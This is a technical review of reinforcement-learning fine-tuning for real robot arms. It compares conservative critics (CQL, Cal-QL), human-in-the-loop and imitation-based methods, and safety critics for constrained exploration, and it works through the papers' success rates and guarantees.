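SAC improves a policy by following the critic's gradient back through the action into the policy's weights. This doesn't suit such models, because a discrete token has no gradient, and in diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in several steps, the gradient becomes unstable over those steps.

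Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, avoid the problem by improving the actions first and then training the policy to imitate them. Their method, PA-RL, does the following at each recorded state:

1. Sample several actions from the current policy, usually 32.
2. Keep the ten with the highest Q.
3. Adjust each of the ten in the direction that raises its Q, for up to ten small steps. Stop early if a step doesn't help.
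4. Pick one of the results at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q). On some tasks, simply take the best one.
5. Train the policy to imitate that action, using the same loss that it would use for a human demonstration.

The critic trains with the Cal-QL loss, except that its Bellman targets also use the improved actions.

Sampling from the policy keeps the search near familiar actions, but it reliably excludes an overrated action only if that action has a very low probability under the policy. If the policy gives the fast slide a probability of 5%, at least one of 32 samples will be a fast slide 81% of the time.

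In simulation, Mark and colleagues replaced step 1 with a search that started from random actions. The search found actions whose values the Cal-QL critic greatly overestimated, and success after pre-training was close to zero. So the calibrated penalty didn't make the critic safe to maximise over all actions. The penalty was useful only with a policy that proposed sensible actions.

In the OpenVLA experiment, a WidowX arm with one fixed camera had to put a toy cabbage on a plate in a sink. The model's training data included this kitchen but not this task. Given only the written instruction, the model succeeded in 40% of 50 attempts, which took an hour and made up the critic's whole offline dataset. After 40 minutes of practice, its success rate rose to 70%. The original model had often grabbed a toy chicken wing instead of the cabbage, and this mistake became much rarer.

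Running a model of this size for every critic update would be too slow, so the system stored 16 of the model's actions for each state and refreshed them between rounds of policy training. The critic was a much smaller network trained only on this task.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials behind the 70%, and the OpenVLA experiment had no comparison without a critic. A different task, putting a cup on a drying rack, did include one. The robot started with a diffusion policy trained on ten demonstrations. Repeatedly imitating its own successful attempts left success at 50%, while PA-RL raised it from 55% to 90%. This is fairly good evidence that a critic helps on a real arm, since both methods could learn from the robot's own attempts. It doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, which was weak here (α = 0.01).

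In a third task, moving a pot to a sink with unfamiliar objects nearby, success rose from 80% to 100%. The diffusion policies needed 40 to 110 minutes of practice.

The cup policy's performance also fell during the first 50 episodes, then recovered and improved over the next 20. The drop occurred even though Mark and colleagues had collected 20 warm-up episodes with the frozen policy before updating it.

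### ConRFT's eight tasks

No one corrected the WidowX during its attempts. In *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an operator could take over the arm during practice, and success rates were higher across a wider range of tasks.

The experiments used a Franka arm that had a wrist camera and a side camera and received ten commands a second. The policy started from Octo, another pre-trained VLA model. Most of Octo stayed frozen while a new output stage was trained. This stage is a consistency policy, a relative of the diffusion policy that needs less computation to produce an action. Each task had 20 or 30 human demonstrations, and a classifier detected success.

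When trained on these demonstrations, Cal-QL alone succeeded in 0% of trials on every task. Chen and colleagues blame the narrow data, and this explanation fits the earlier simulated results.

They therefore gave the policy a loss with two terms:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_\pi-a_{\text{demo}}\rVert\big]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_\pi)\big]$$

The first term pulls the policy's action towards the demonstrated one. The second favours actions with high Q-values. During offline training, β was 1 and η was 0.1, so imitation dominated. The critic still used the Cal-QL loss, again with α = 0.01.

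Online fine-tuning changed four things:

- The weights became β = 0.5 and η = 1, which made the critic 20 times as influential relative to imitation.
- The critic's loss lost its conservative penalty and became the ordinary squared Bellman error.
- Half of each batch came from the demonstrations and half from practice.
- An operator with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving the arm, could take over at any time. The algorithm added these corrections to the demonstrations.

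The table shows success in 20 trials per task. HG-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, also uses an operator's corrections but learns from them only by imitation.

| Task | Minutes of practice | Imitation only, offline | Imitation and Cal-QL, offline | HG-DAgger | PA-RL | ConRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a banana to a plate | 45 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Put a spoon on a cloth | 45 | 50% | 55% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
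| Open a drawer | 15 | 35% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Put bread in a toaster | 45 | 65% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| Press the toaster's button | 30 | 30% | 30% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Put toast on a plate | 60 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Insert a chair wheel | 60 | 35% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Hang a decorative knot | 90 | 55% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Average | 49 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 65.0% | 71.3% | 96.3% |

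Chen and colleagues give the training time as 45 to 90 minutes in their summary, although two of the tasks took only 15 and 30 minutes. Successful fine-tuning also made the arm faster. The average attempt shortened from 57.5 commands to 30.7, or from about six seconds to three.

Imitating more demonstrations was less effective than ConRFT. On three of the tasks, imitating 150 human demonstrations gave an average success rate of 58%. ConRFT reached 93% on the same tasks with far fewer demonstrations and roughly 100 attempts by the robot.

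### How much of the gain came from the critic

Before practice began, the critic made no difference to average success. Imitation with and without Cal-QL each succeeded in 63 of 160 trials.

During practice, imitating the operator's corrections raised the average success rate by about 26 percentage points, while ConRFT raised it by 57. Learning from rewards through a critic probably accounts for much of the difference of about 31 points. But the difference can't be credited to pessimism, because the critic no longer had a pessimism penalty by then.

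In this comparison, PA-RL used a Cal-QL critic without human corrections and gained 32 points. It did slightly worse than before on the chair wheel, where success depends on precise alignment. Chen and colleagues suggest that its critic couldn't generalise to different wheel and slot positions.

The pre-trained policy mattered at least as much as the critic or the operator. HIL-SERL, a version of SERL with human corrections, has both a critic and an operator but starts without a pre-trained policy. With the same number of episodes, its average success rate was only 31.9%. It can learn such tasks, but usually needs more than two hours per task.

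On two tasks, Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning from imitation alone with fine-tuning from imitation plus a critic pre-trained with Cal-QL. The two policies began with similar success rates, but the one without the pre-trained critic needed more interventions. They attribute this to severe forgetting early in fine-tuning.

This supports pre-training a critic, but the comparison was presumably with an untrained one. Nobody ran the arm with a critic pre-trained on the ordinary Bellman error, so the experiment can't show that the penalty helped. With α = 0.01, the penalty may have been too small to matter for familiar actions. If the policy picks an action five times as often as it appears in the data, the single-state formula for CQL would lower the action's estimated value by 0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.04, while completing the task earns 10. The reduction could still be large for actions that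 hardly appear in the data.

### A better reward with the same critic

The next system that used Cal-QL on a real robot got most of its improvement from changing the reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video to estimate how much of a task is complete. It needs one human demonstration to adapt to a new task. If Φ(s) is its progress estimate, from 0 to 1, the robot's reward for a step is

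$$r=r_{\text{success}}+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With a discount of 0.98, moving from 50% to 60% complete gives a reward of 0.98 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.088. Staying at 60% gives −0.012, so the robot can't gain reward by hovering near the goal. Replacing this formula with a less careful use of the progress estimates lowered average success on three real tasks from 85% to 41%, because the policy stopped at states that were good enough.

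The full system averaged a 95.2% success rate across eight tasks, including insertion, folding and completing a circuit. ConRFT with a plain success reward averaged 68.0%, and imitating 50 demonstrations gave 9.8%. Since ConRFT also uses Cal-QL in pre-training, the 27-point difference probably comes mainly from the reward.

Tan and colleagues describe this as 95% success after about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice. But in their results table, 150 is the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate. That would be about 76%, so reaching 95% may have taken longer.

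They also tested three of the final policies under changed conditions. The policies succeeded in 58 of 60 trials in the original setting, 49 with different objects, 49 with a different layout and 51 with a different background. Imitation succeeded in 20 of 60 trials in the original setting and in 6 to 12 under the changed conditions. The practised policies were clearly more robust, but even a new background caused some failures.

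### Replacing the conservative critic

Other recent systems don't use a conservative critic, partly because robotics labs often have a few successful demonstrations rather than the large, mixed datasets that suit CQL.

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, start with a policy trained by imitation and derive a critic from it. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. It then estimates the value of an action as

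$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)+\mathcal H(s)$$

Here π is the imitation policy, and V̂(s) is an estimate of its average return from state s, learned from a first batch of attempts. 𝓗(s) is the policy's entropy, which makes the corrections to V̂ average to zero.

Suppose the imitation policy presses slowly 70% of the time, wiggles 20% and slides fast 10%. The estimated values of these actions are then V̂ + 0.45, V̂ − 0.81 and V̂ − 1.50. Like CQL, this method gives rare actions low values even when they are good, but it needs neither a penalty nor the original demonstrations.

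During practice, Q2RL keeps this critic frozen and trains a new policy and a second critic that starts from the same values. At every step, the frozen critic evaluates an action proposed by the imitation policy, the second critic evaluates one proposed by the new policy, and the robot takes the action with the higher value.

On a Franka arm, each task had 50 to 100 demonstrations and at most two and a half hours of practice. The comparison method, IBRL, also chooses between an imitation policy and a learning policy, but uses one critic that starts from random weights. The project page for *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* gives these success rates:

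| Task | Imitation | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Pipe assembly | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Placing two parts in a tray, with more objects than in the demonstrations | 35% | 0% | 70% |

In 20 trials, 95% and 100% differ by only one failure, but the other two differences are large. The new policy mostly took over for difficult contact, such as the final insertion of the pipe, while the imitation policy handled simpler movements.

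Dodeja and colleagues ran Cal-QL in simulation but not on the arm. On the kitchen task with 19 complete demonstrations, which no method could use during practice, Q2RL ended at 91%, the warm-start method of Zhou and colleagues at 64% and Cal-QL at 23%. The imitation policy, which needed no reinforcement learning, was at 69%, so both methods that relied on Cal-QL did worse than it in this setting. On the pen task, where the recordings supported good pre-training, all three methods did about equally well.

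The warm-start method did best at opening a simulated door, with a 100% success rate compared with 87% for Q2RL. But it did so by exploiting the simulator, using movements a real hand couldn't make.

*RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of critic, an IQL critic that estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average. The paper trains a flow policy on human demonstrations and then updates it with a version of PPO, a method that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. Before the final online stage, the robot alternates between offline training and collecting new attempts. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded.

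Successes in 20 trials rose from 12 to 20 for picking up a toy eggplant, from 10 to 20 for peg insertion, from 9 to 18 for pouring and from 5 to 17 for retrieving an object from a cabinet. On the eggplant task, imitation on the same amount of data reached 14 successes, compared with 18 for the offline version of RoboFFT, so the extra recordings alone don't explain the improvement. RoboFFT is cautious because it limits policy updates and repeatedly imitates the demonstrations, not because it pushes down the critic's values.

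### Ordinary SAC after training in simulation

The largest study in this group, *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), used plain SAC. It included more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a fast remote-controlled car. The policies were first trained in simulators, not on recorded robot data, so the study doesn't directly test offline pre-training. But a critic trained in simulation also becomes unreliable when the robot enters the real world.

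They also describe a "downward spiral", but theirs starts with values that are too high, which lead the policy into less familiar states. In a simulated version of the car task, plain SAC developed large positive errors as its performance fell.

Their remedy is to keep old data or collect warm-up data, restore the full training state from the simulator, and update the policy slowly. They explain the last part with a bound on how far a critic's error can distort one policy update:

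$$\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{eq}}\rVert\ \le\ \beta_\pi\,c\,q^{M}\,\lVert e\rVert$$

θ is the policy's weights after the update, and θ_eq is what they would have been with a fully adjusted critic. The critic's initial error is e, and q is the share of the error that remains after one critic update. M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, β_π is the policy's learning rate, and c measures how sensitive the policy update is to the critic.

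If q is 0.9, each critic update leaves 90% of the remaining error, so the four updates in Zhou and colleagues' method leave 66% of the original error, and 20 updates would leave 12%. The bound is a local approximation that assumes each critic update reduces the error, which would not hold if the critic diverged badly.

On the real robots, As and colleagues found that training only on new data, skipping the warm start, or updating the policy and critic equally often could each make learning unstable. With the full recipe, performance improved steadily without a conservative penalty. This is the best evidence from hardware that updating the policy slowly and using suitable data can partly replace pessimism.

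### Where the protection came from

The next table compares the protections and the reported incidents in the six experiments that started from recorded data or a pre-trained policy.

| Experiment | Conservative penalty | Protection described | Incidents or interventions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | before practice | gripper kept closed and inside a box around the hole | no count |
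| Mark and colleagues | before and during practice | none; a person reset the objects | no count |
| Chen and colleagues | before practice | compliant control, an operator, an imitation term | intervention rates as curves; collisions mentioned but not counted |
| Tan and colleagues | Cal-QL, stages not specified in the main text | a human in the loop | no count in the main text |
| Dodeja and colleagues | none | compliant control, an imitation term | two faults with IBRL, none with Q2RL |
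| Li and colleagues | none | limited policy updates | no count in the main text |

Compliant control here means an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave somewhat like a spring. If its stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy commands a position one centimetre inside a solid board, the arm pushes with about 10 newtons. Whatever the critic's values are, the force can't rise much above that as long as the commanded position can't move much farther into the board.

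Both of IBRL's faults happened during peg insertion, when the arm pressed so hard on the board that it shut down, even though Dodeja and colleagues had carefully tuned the controller beforehand and used the same settings for every method. Dodeja and colleagues credit Q2RL's lack of faults to its imitation term, its choice between two policies and its initial critic, but they didn't test these separately on the arm. Two faults are also weak evidence of a difference between the methods. If the two methods were equally likely to cause a fault, there would be a one in four chance that both faults happened with IBRL.

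In ConRFT, the human operator was the main protection against collisions and excessive force. But operators also intervened when the arm was merely stuck, so the intervention rate doesn't measure danger. Interventions also inflate the success rates during training, because an attempt that an operator rescued could still count as a success.

None of these experiments compared contact forces or damage with and without a conservative penalty. ConRFT's reward was 10 for completing the task and −0.05 for each step, with no penalty for force, so a faster insertion earned more even if it pressed harder. The policy's inputs included the arm's force and torque readings, so Chen and colleagues could have reported peak forces alongside the success rates.

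## Critics that are pessimistic about failure

ConRFT's reward ignored force, so a critic trained on it couldn't learn that an insertion was too rough. The usual remedy is to record harm separately, as a cost, and train a second critic to predict it. CQL's penalty has the wrong sign for this second critic because it lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions, and underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it.

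Suppose that pressing slowly breaks the frame in 2% of attempts and the fast slide breaks it in 30%. The recordings contain no fast slides, and the critic's estimate of their risk is 25%. If the penalty lowers that estimate by 25 percentage points, to zero, the fast slide looks like the safest command available. A cautious critic has to overestimate the risk instead, for example at 50%.

### A cost and a limit

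A constrained decision process (in full, a constrained Markov decision process) is the usual model of states, actions and rewards with two additions: a cost for each state and a limit χ on the total cost. The aim is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_R^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^{\pi}\le\chi$$

where V_R is the expected return and V_C the expected total cost of an attempt.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost to 1 when something catastrophic happens, such as a walking robot falling over, and to 0 otherwise. A failure ends the attempt, so V_C is the probability of failure, and χ = 0.03 allows an average of three failures per 100 attempts. In the peg task, a cracked frame would have a cost of 1 and a gentle miss would have a cost of 0.

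Many methods for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier λ, like the one that adjusts α in CQL. They train the policy to maximise V_R − λ(V_C − χ), and increase λ while the cost V_C is above the limit χ.

### Reversing the penalty

The safety critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability of failure after taking action a in state s. Its loss is CQL's with the signs of the two pushes swapped:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y_C)^2\big]$$

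The target y_C is the usual Bellman target with the cost in place of the reward, and D holds the robot's own attempts plus any recordings. The critic's estimates now go up for actions that the policy favours and down for actions that are common in the data. For a single state, the earlier formula becomes

$$Q_C(a)=c(a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

where c(a) is the true failure probability. Here it is for the earlier pair of actions, with α = 0.2 and invented risks:

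| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, β | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share under the policy, π | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True failure probability, c | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Learned value, Q_C | −0.055 | 0.40 |

The critic estimates the policy's average risk as 0.1725, well above the true 0.06, so it is cautious on average. But its estimate for the common action is too low, and even negative. CQL's reward critic was also too optimistic about the common action, giving it too high a value. This error is more serious in a safety critic, because the algorithm uses Q_C to accept or reject single actions.

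### Rejecting risky actions

The robot collects data in rounds, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues choose its actions like this:

1. Before each round, set the threshold ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_C), where V̂_C is the share of attempts that failed in the previous round.
2. In each state, draw an action from the policy, and execute it if Q_C is at most ε.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.
4. If no action passes, execute the one with the lowest Q_C.

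After the round, the algorithm updates the critic, the policy and λ, and limits how far the policy can move.

The threshold ε is very strict. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a failure rate of 1% in the last round, ε is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If 3% of attempts failed, ε is zero. If more failed, ε is negative and no valid probability can pass. The threshold also starts at zero in the first round. The fallback therefore probably chooses many of the actions early in training.

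The least bad of 100 sampled actions can still be bad. If only one in a thousand of the policy's actions is safe, a sample of 100 will contain no safe action about 90% of the time. The algorithm has no option to stop the robot when this happens.

The paper also describes the rule in a slightly different way, in which the robot draws all 100 actions and executes the passing one with the lowest Q_C. In this version, the threshold never changes what the robot does, because the robot executes the action with the lowest Q_C of the 100 whether or not any of them pass.

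### The bound on the failure probability

With high probability, the failure probability of each new policy satisfies

$$V_C^{\pi_{\text{new}}}\ \le\ \chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- χ is the chosen limit.
- ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's measured failure rate. It can be large when attempts are few. A policy that fails 3% of the time will get through 20 attempts without a failure 54% of the time.
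- Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the risk that the new policy's actions add, on average. Pessimism helps here, because a larger Δ lowers the bound.
- δ limits the size of each policy update, measured by the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.
- ε_C is the largest change in risk, in any state, from replacing the old policy's action with the new policy's.

The last term allows for the new policy visiting different and possibly more dangerous states. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 1,400 ε_C. The term adds less than 0.03 to the bound only if ε_C is below about 0.00002, which means no update may change the risk in any state by more than about two in 100,000. If ε_C is 0.001, the term is 1.4, which is more than the maximum probability of 1.

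A large enough Δ could cancel this term. ε_C depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update, and the paper uses a worst-case value of 2 instead. The term is then about 2,800, and Δ has to be above 28 to cancel it. If the critic's values lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities should, Δ can't be more than 2, which is too small.

The worst case is harsher than it needs to be. If the limit on policy updates held in every state, not only on average, ε_C would be at most about 0.07. But the last term could still reach 99, and cancelling it would take a Δ of 0.99, which means the critic would overstate the added risk by nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

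Raising α increases Δ, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a critic with very high failure estimates would reject every action and stop the robot, so they cap the draws at 100. The cap undermines the proof, which assumes that every executed action passes the threshold. They also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training.

Under a further theorem, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks over time and Δ cancels the last term. The bound also contains a factor of the square root of the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot arm.

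### Failures in simulation

The experiments used five simulated tasks: a point and a car avoiding traps, a Franka arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot walking. With χ = 0.03 (one appendix caption gives 0.05) and four runs per task, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. It also had fewer failures than ordinary training with 10 subtracted from the reward for each failure, the simplest way to put harm into the reward.

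The robots failed even with χ set to zero, because the critic is inaccurate at the start. A robot that learns about failure only from its own attempts has to fail a few times before it can predict failure. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. At ten commands a second, those episodes could take almost seven hours of movement, far longer than any of the practice sessions on real arms.

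It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reversed penalty. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α gave nearly the same performance, and no reported comparison sets α to zero. The closest comparison replaces the penalty with disagreement among 20 critics. It also ended with almost no failures, but took longer to get there. So the penalty seems to help most early on, when a physical robot most needs protection.

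### Learning about harm from mostly harmless data

Recordings could give a safety critic some examples of failure before the robot moves. On the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 steps labelled safe or unsafe, and failures during training dropped significantly.

Most recordings are less useful than this because they contain little harm. If ten of the 17,000 recorded steps in the peg dataset were damaging, a critic that always predicted no damage would be right on 99.94% of the steps.

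*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies fine-tuning a policy and a cost critic that were trained on such data. Its main offline method, CPQ, raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, much as the reversed CQL penalty does. Trained on the harmless data, the resulting critic assigns a cost near zero to recorded actions and a high cost to all others. The policy then has little incentive to try new actions, even when it is well below its cost limit.

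On BallCircle, a simulated task with a limit of 20 on the average cost of an episode, the offline policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of ordinary fine-tuning, with three new episodes for each update, the reward had dropped to 55 and the cost to zero.

The cost critic's ranking of actions by harm was also wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared this ranking with the costs that followed, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. On the CarRun task, the correlation was −0.43 for recorded actions and −0.24 for random starting points, so the critic tended to rate more harmful actions as safer.

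The Lagrange multiplier, λ, caused a separate problem. On BallCircle, one offline method ended with λ at about 1,500, while fine-tuning needed about 0.65. At 1,500, an action has to earn 1,500 more reward to justify one more unit of cost, so the policy avoids nearly every action it expects to incur cost. Starting λ at zero instead led to large violations until λ had risen enough.

### Realigning the critics before practice

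Their method, Marvel, deals with these two problems separately. Before fine-tuning, it freezes the policy and retrains the reward and cost critics on the recordings with ordinary Bellman backups. A small entropy term raises both estimates where the policy is uncertain. This retraining resembles the first stage of Luo and colleagues' critic reconstruction, but it also covers the cost critic.

On CarRun, the cost critic's rank correlation rose from −0.43 to 0.49 for recorded actions, but only from −0.24 to 0.13 for random starting points. On BallCircle, the correlation after retraining was 0.83 for recorded actions and 0.36 for random starting points. The critic therefore remained least accurate on unfamiliar actions, where accuracy matters most for safety.

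During fine-tuning, a controller sets λ from the costs of recent episodes:

$$\lambda_t=\max\big(0,\;K_p\,\tilde e_t+I_t+K_d\,D_t\big)$$

Here ẽ is the smoothed amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, I accumulates past excesses, and D measures how fast the cost has been rising. The weights K_p and K_d, and the rate at which I accumulates, also change during training. K_p grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

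The table gives reward and cost for several tasks, averaged over five runs. "Early" means after 100 updates (800 for HalfCheetah), and "end" means after 500 (4,000 for HalfCheetah).

| Task | Offline policy | Ordinary fine-tuning, early | Marvel, early | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
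| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| CarRun, other offline method | 270 / 17.0 | 399 / 38.1 | 410 / 60.0 | 511 / 19.2 |

Marvel clearly fine-tunes better than the ordinary procedure, but the results only partly fit the explanation that inherited critics are too cautious, because ordinary fine-tuning was above the cost limit at the early checkpoint on four of the six tasks in the main comparison. A critic that ranks harmful actions as safer could explain why cost was above the limit on some tasks and not on others, since it can push the policy towards harm as easily as away from it.

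Marvel itself can be unsafe for a while. The last row shows a policy that started below the limit and had three times the allowed cost after 300 episodes. Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that costs can spike at the start of fine-tuning. The retraining removes most of the cost critic's pessimism, which encourages exploration, and the controller raises λ only after the robot has incurred the cost. That may be acceptable if the robot briefly exceeds a speed limit, but not if it cracks its frame.

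On BallCircle, the final reward was 64 after retraining only the cost critic, 365 after retraining only the reward critic, 511 after retraining both, and 604 after also adding the entropy term. When the retraining stage started from random critics instead of the pre-trained ones, the policy ended with a reward of 1 and a cost of 51. Unlike in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the pre-trained critics were worth keeping here, at least with Marvel's short retraining.

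Cal-QL with the same controller did reasonably well on four tasks but worse than Marvel. This makes sense because Cal-QL's floor corrects reward estimates, but Cal-QL has no equivalent floor for cost. SAC went far above the cost limit, even with the same controller and the old recordings mixed in. Keeping the recordings often protects returns, but here it was not enough to limit harm. All of these experiments were in simulation.

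### Average limits and state-by-state limits

Marvel's final costs are mostly just under 20, as one would expect when the limit applies only to the average. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 200 in each of ten others averages exactly 20, so it meets the limit even though one episode in ten has a cost far above 20. The limit on failure probability similarly restricts how often failures happen but not where.

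A state-by-state limit requires the policy to avoid violations at every step. A state is feasible if some policy can start there and never violate the limit. If the peg has already jammed and any movement will crack the frame, the state is infeasible, and the robot can only limit the damage.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, learn which states are feasible from recordings. Their method, FOCAL, gives each state a violation score h(s) of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has any. A feasibility critic, which they call a hazard critic, then estimates the worst score that will follow an action. Its Bellman target is

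$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),\,\hat V_h(s')\big)$$

An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, whereas this one keeps the highest. With γ = 0.99, a harmless state has a value of −0.01 + 24.75 = 24.74 if the next state's value is 25, and −1 if its future is also harmless. A value above zero means that a violation is coming.

Discounting still reduces the effect of distant violations. An unavoidable violation raises the value above zero only if it is less than about 325 steps away, or 32 seconds at ten commands a second. If the score for a violation were 1 instead of 25, this limit would fall to about seven seconds.

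FOCAL trains two hazard critics and uses the higher, more cautious estimate. For reward, it uses the lower of two estimates. The policy learns to increase reward in states that look feasible and to reduce hazard in states that don't, while staying close to the recorded actions. This avoids choosing a λ.

To choose an action, FOCAL generates 16 candidates and discards those with a hazard above zero. It executes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest hazard, the same fallback that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use. It also varies the candidates less when the state is close to infeasible. On one simulated car task, this reduced the cost to 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 times when the variation was fixed.

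### How well feasibility critics work

FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all 26 simulated tasks, and so did FISOR, an earlier method that also uses feasibility. FOCAL earned more reward on average than FISOR on two of the three groups of tasks. On the driving tasks, the rewards were about equal (0.35 and 0.36), but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 of the limit and FISOR's was 0.25.

CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, did much worse. Its cost averaged 11.5 times the limit on the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the driving tasks it was safe, with a cost of 0.24 times the limit, but its reward was slightly below zero. High cost estimates for unfamiliar actions are evidently not enough to make a policy safe, and they can also keep it from earning a positive reward.

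The benchmark records average cost, so these tests don't show how often FOCAL violated its own state-by-state limit. Averages can also hide differences between training runs. On one car task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 of the limit over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large means at least one run exceeded the limit.

Keswani and colleagues say that FOCAL gives no state-by-state guarantee. The critic classifies some unsafe actions as feasible, and its accuracy depends on how well the recordings cover the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Many robot datasets cover this boundary poorly because the operators were trying to stay away from it. The paper leaves online fine-tuning to future work.

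### A transformer with a cost critic

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the average-cost limit but add learned critics to imitation. Their policy, QPT, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions, a target reward and a target cost. The training loss adds two terms to imitation, one favouring high estimated reward and one favouring low estimated cost.

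When the robot acts, QPT proposes an action for each of several pairs of targets. It discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds their cost target and executes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. An operator can tighten the cost limit without retraining the policy.

QPT trains two cost critics and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman target. This copies the standard remedy for overestimated rewards, but it is a flaw when estimating harm, where the higher estimate is the cautious choice. If the true cost is 3 and the two estimates are 1 and 5, the target uses 1, whereas FOCAL's rule would use 5. Later backups pass the underestimate to earlier steps, which makes it easier for dangerous actions to pass the filter.

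QPT nevertheless stayed within the average limit of 10 on all 38 simulated tasks. Imitation limits how far the policy can follow a bad estimate, which may be why the flaw did little visible damage. On a hopping task, adding only the cost term to imitation lowered the cost from 0.65 to 0.22 of the limit, but reward fell from 0.54 to 0.15. The full method reached a reward of 0.88 with a cost of 0.45 of the limit.

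Two details make the safety result less impressive. Hu and colleagues used test results to choose the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit. A lab would have to run unsafe policies on its robot to choose the same way. Plain imitation of only the safe recordings, without a cost critic, also met the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks. QPT's advantage was mainly in reward, especially on the driving tasks, where it averaged 0.71 compared with 0.36 for imitation.

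The accompanying theorem covers worlds that nearly always respond to an action in the same way. If an attempt has 100 steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, the total cost is at most 100. But if the response is unexpected in 1% of steps, the theorem's main error term is at least 400. Contact between a peg and a frame probably produces unexpected responses more than 1% of the time.

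## What the guarantees leave uncovered on a robot

The theorems about CQL and Cal-QL concern expected return under the conditions in which the data was recorded. A robot can do harm without lowering its return, and it rarely works for long under exactly those conditions. Unlimited data would remove the sampling error from the theorems, and better mathematics might extend them to neural networks, but neither would remove these two limits.

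### Faster attempts and harder contact

ConRFT gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 per step. Shortening the average attempt from 57.5 commands to 30.7 therefore raised the return of a successful attempt from about 7.1 to 8.5, ignoring discounting. If the arm had followed the same path faster, it would have moved 1.9 times as fast and had 3.5 times the kinetic energy in any collision. Some of the time saved probably came from hesitating less, so the real increase was likely smaller. Either way, the new policy has the higher return, so it counts as better under a bound on return.

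A force penalty in the reward discourages hard contact but doesn't set a limit on force. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, whose reward is its forward speed minus several penalties, including 0.0005 times the squared contact force. A force of 40 newtons therefore reduces the reward by 0.8. A gait that hits the ground this hard can still earn more reward if it makes the robot more than 0.8 metres per second faster.

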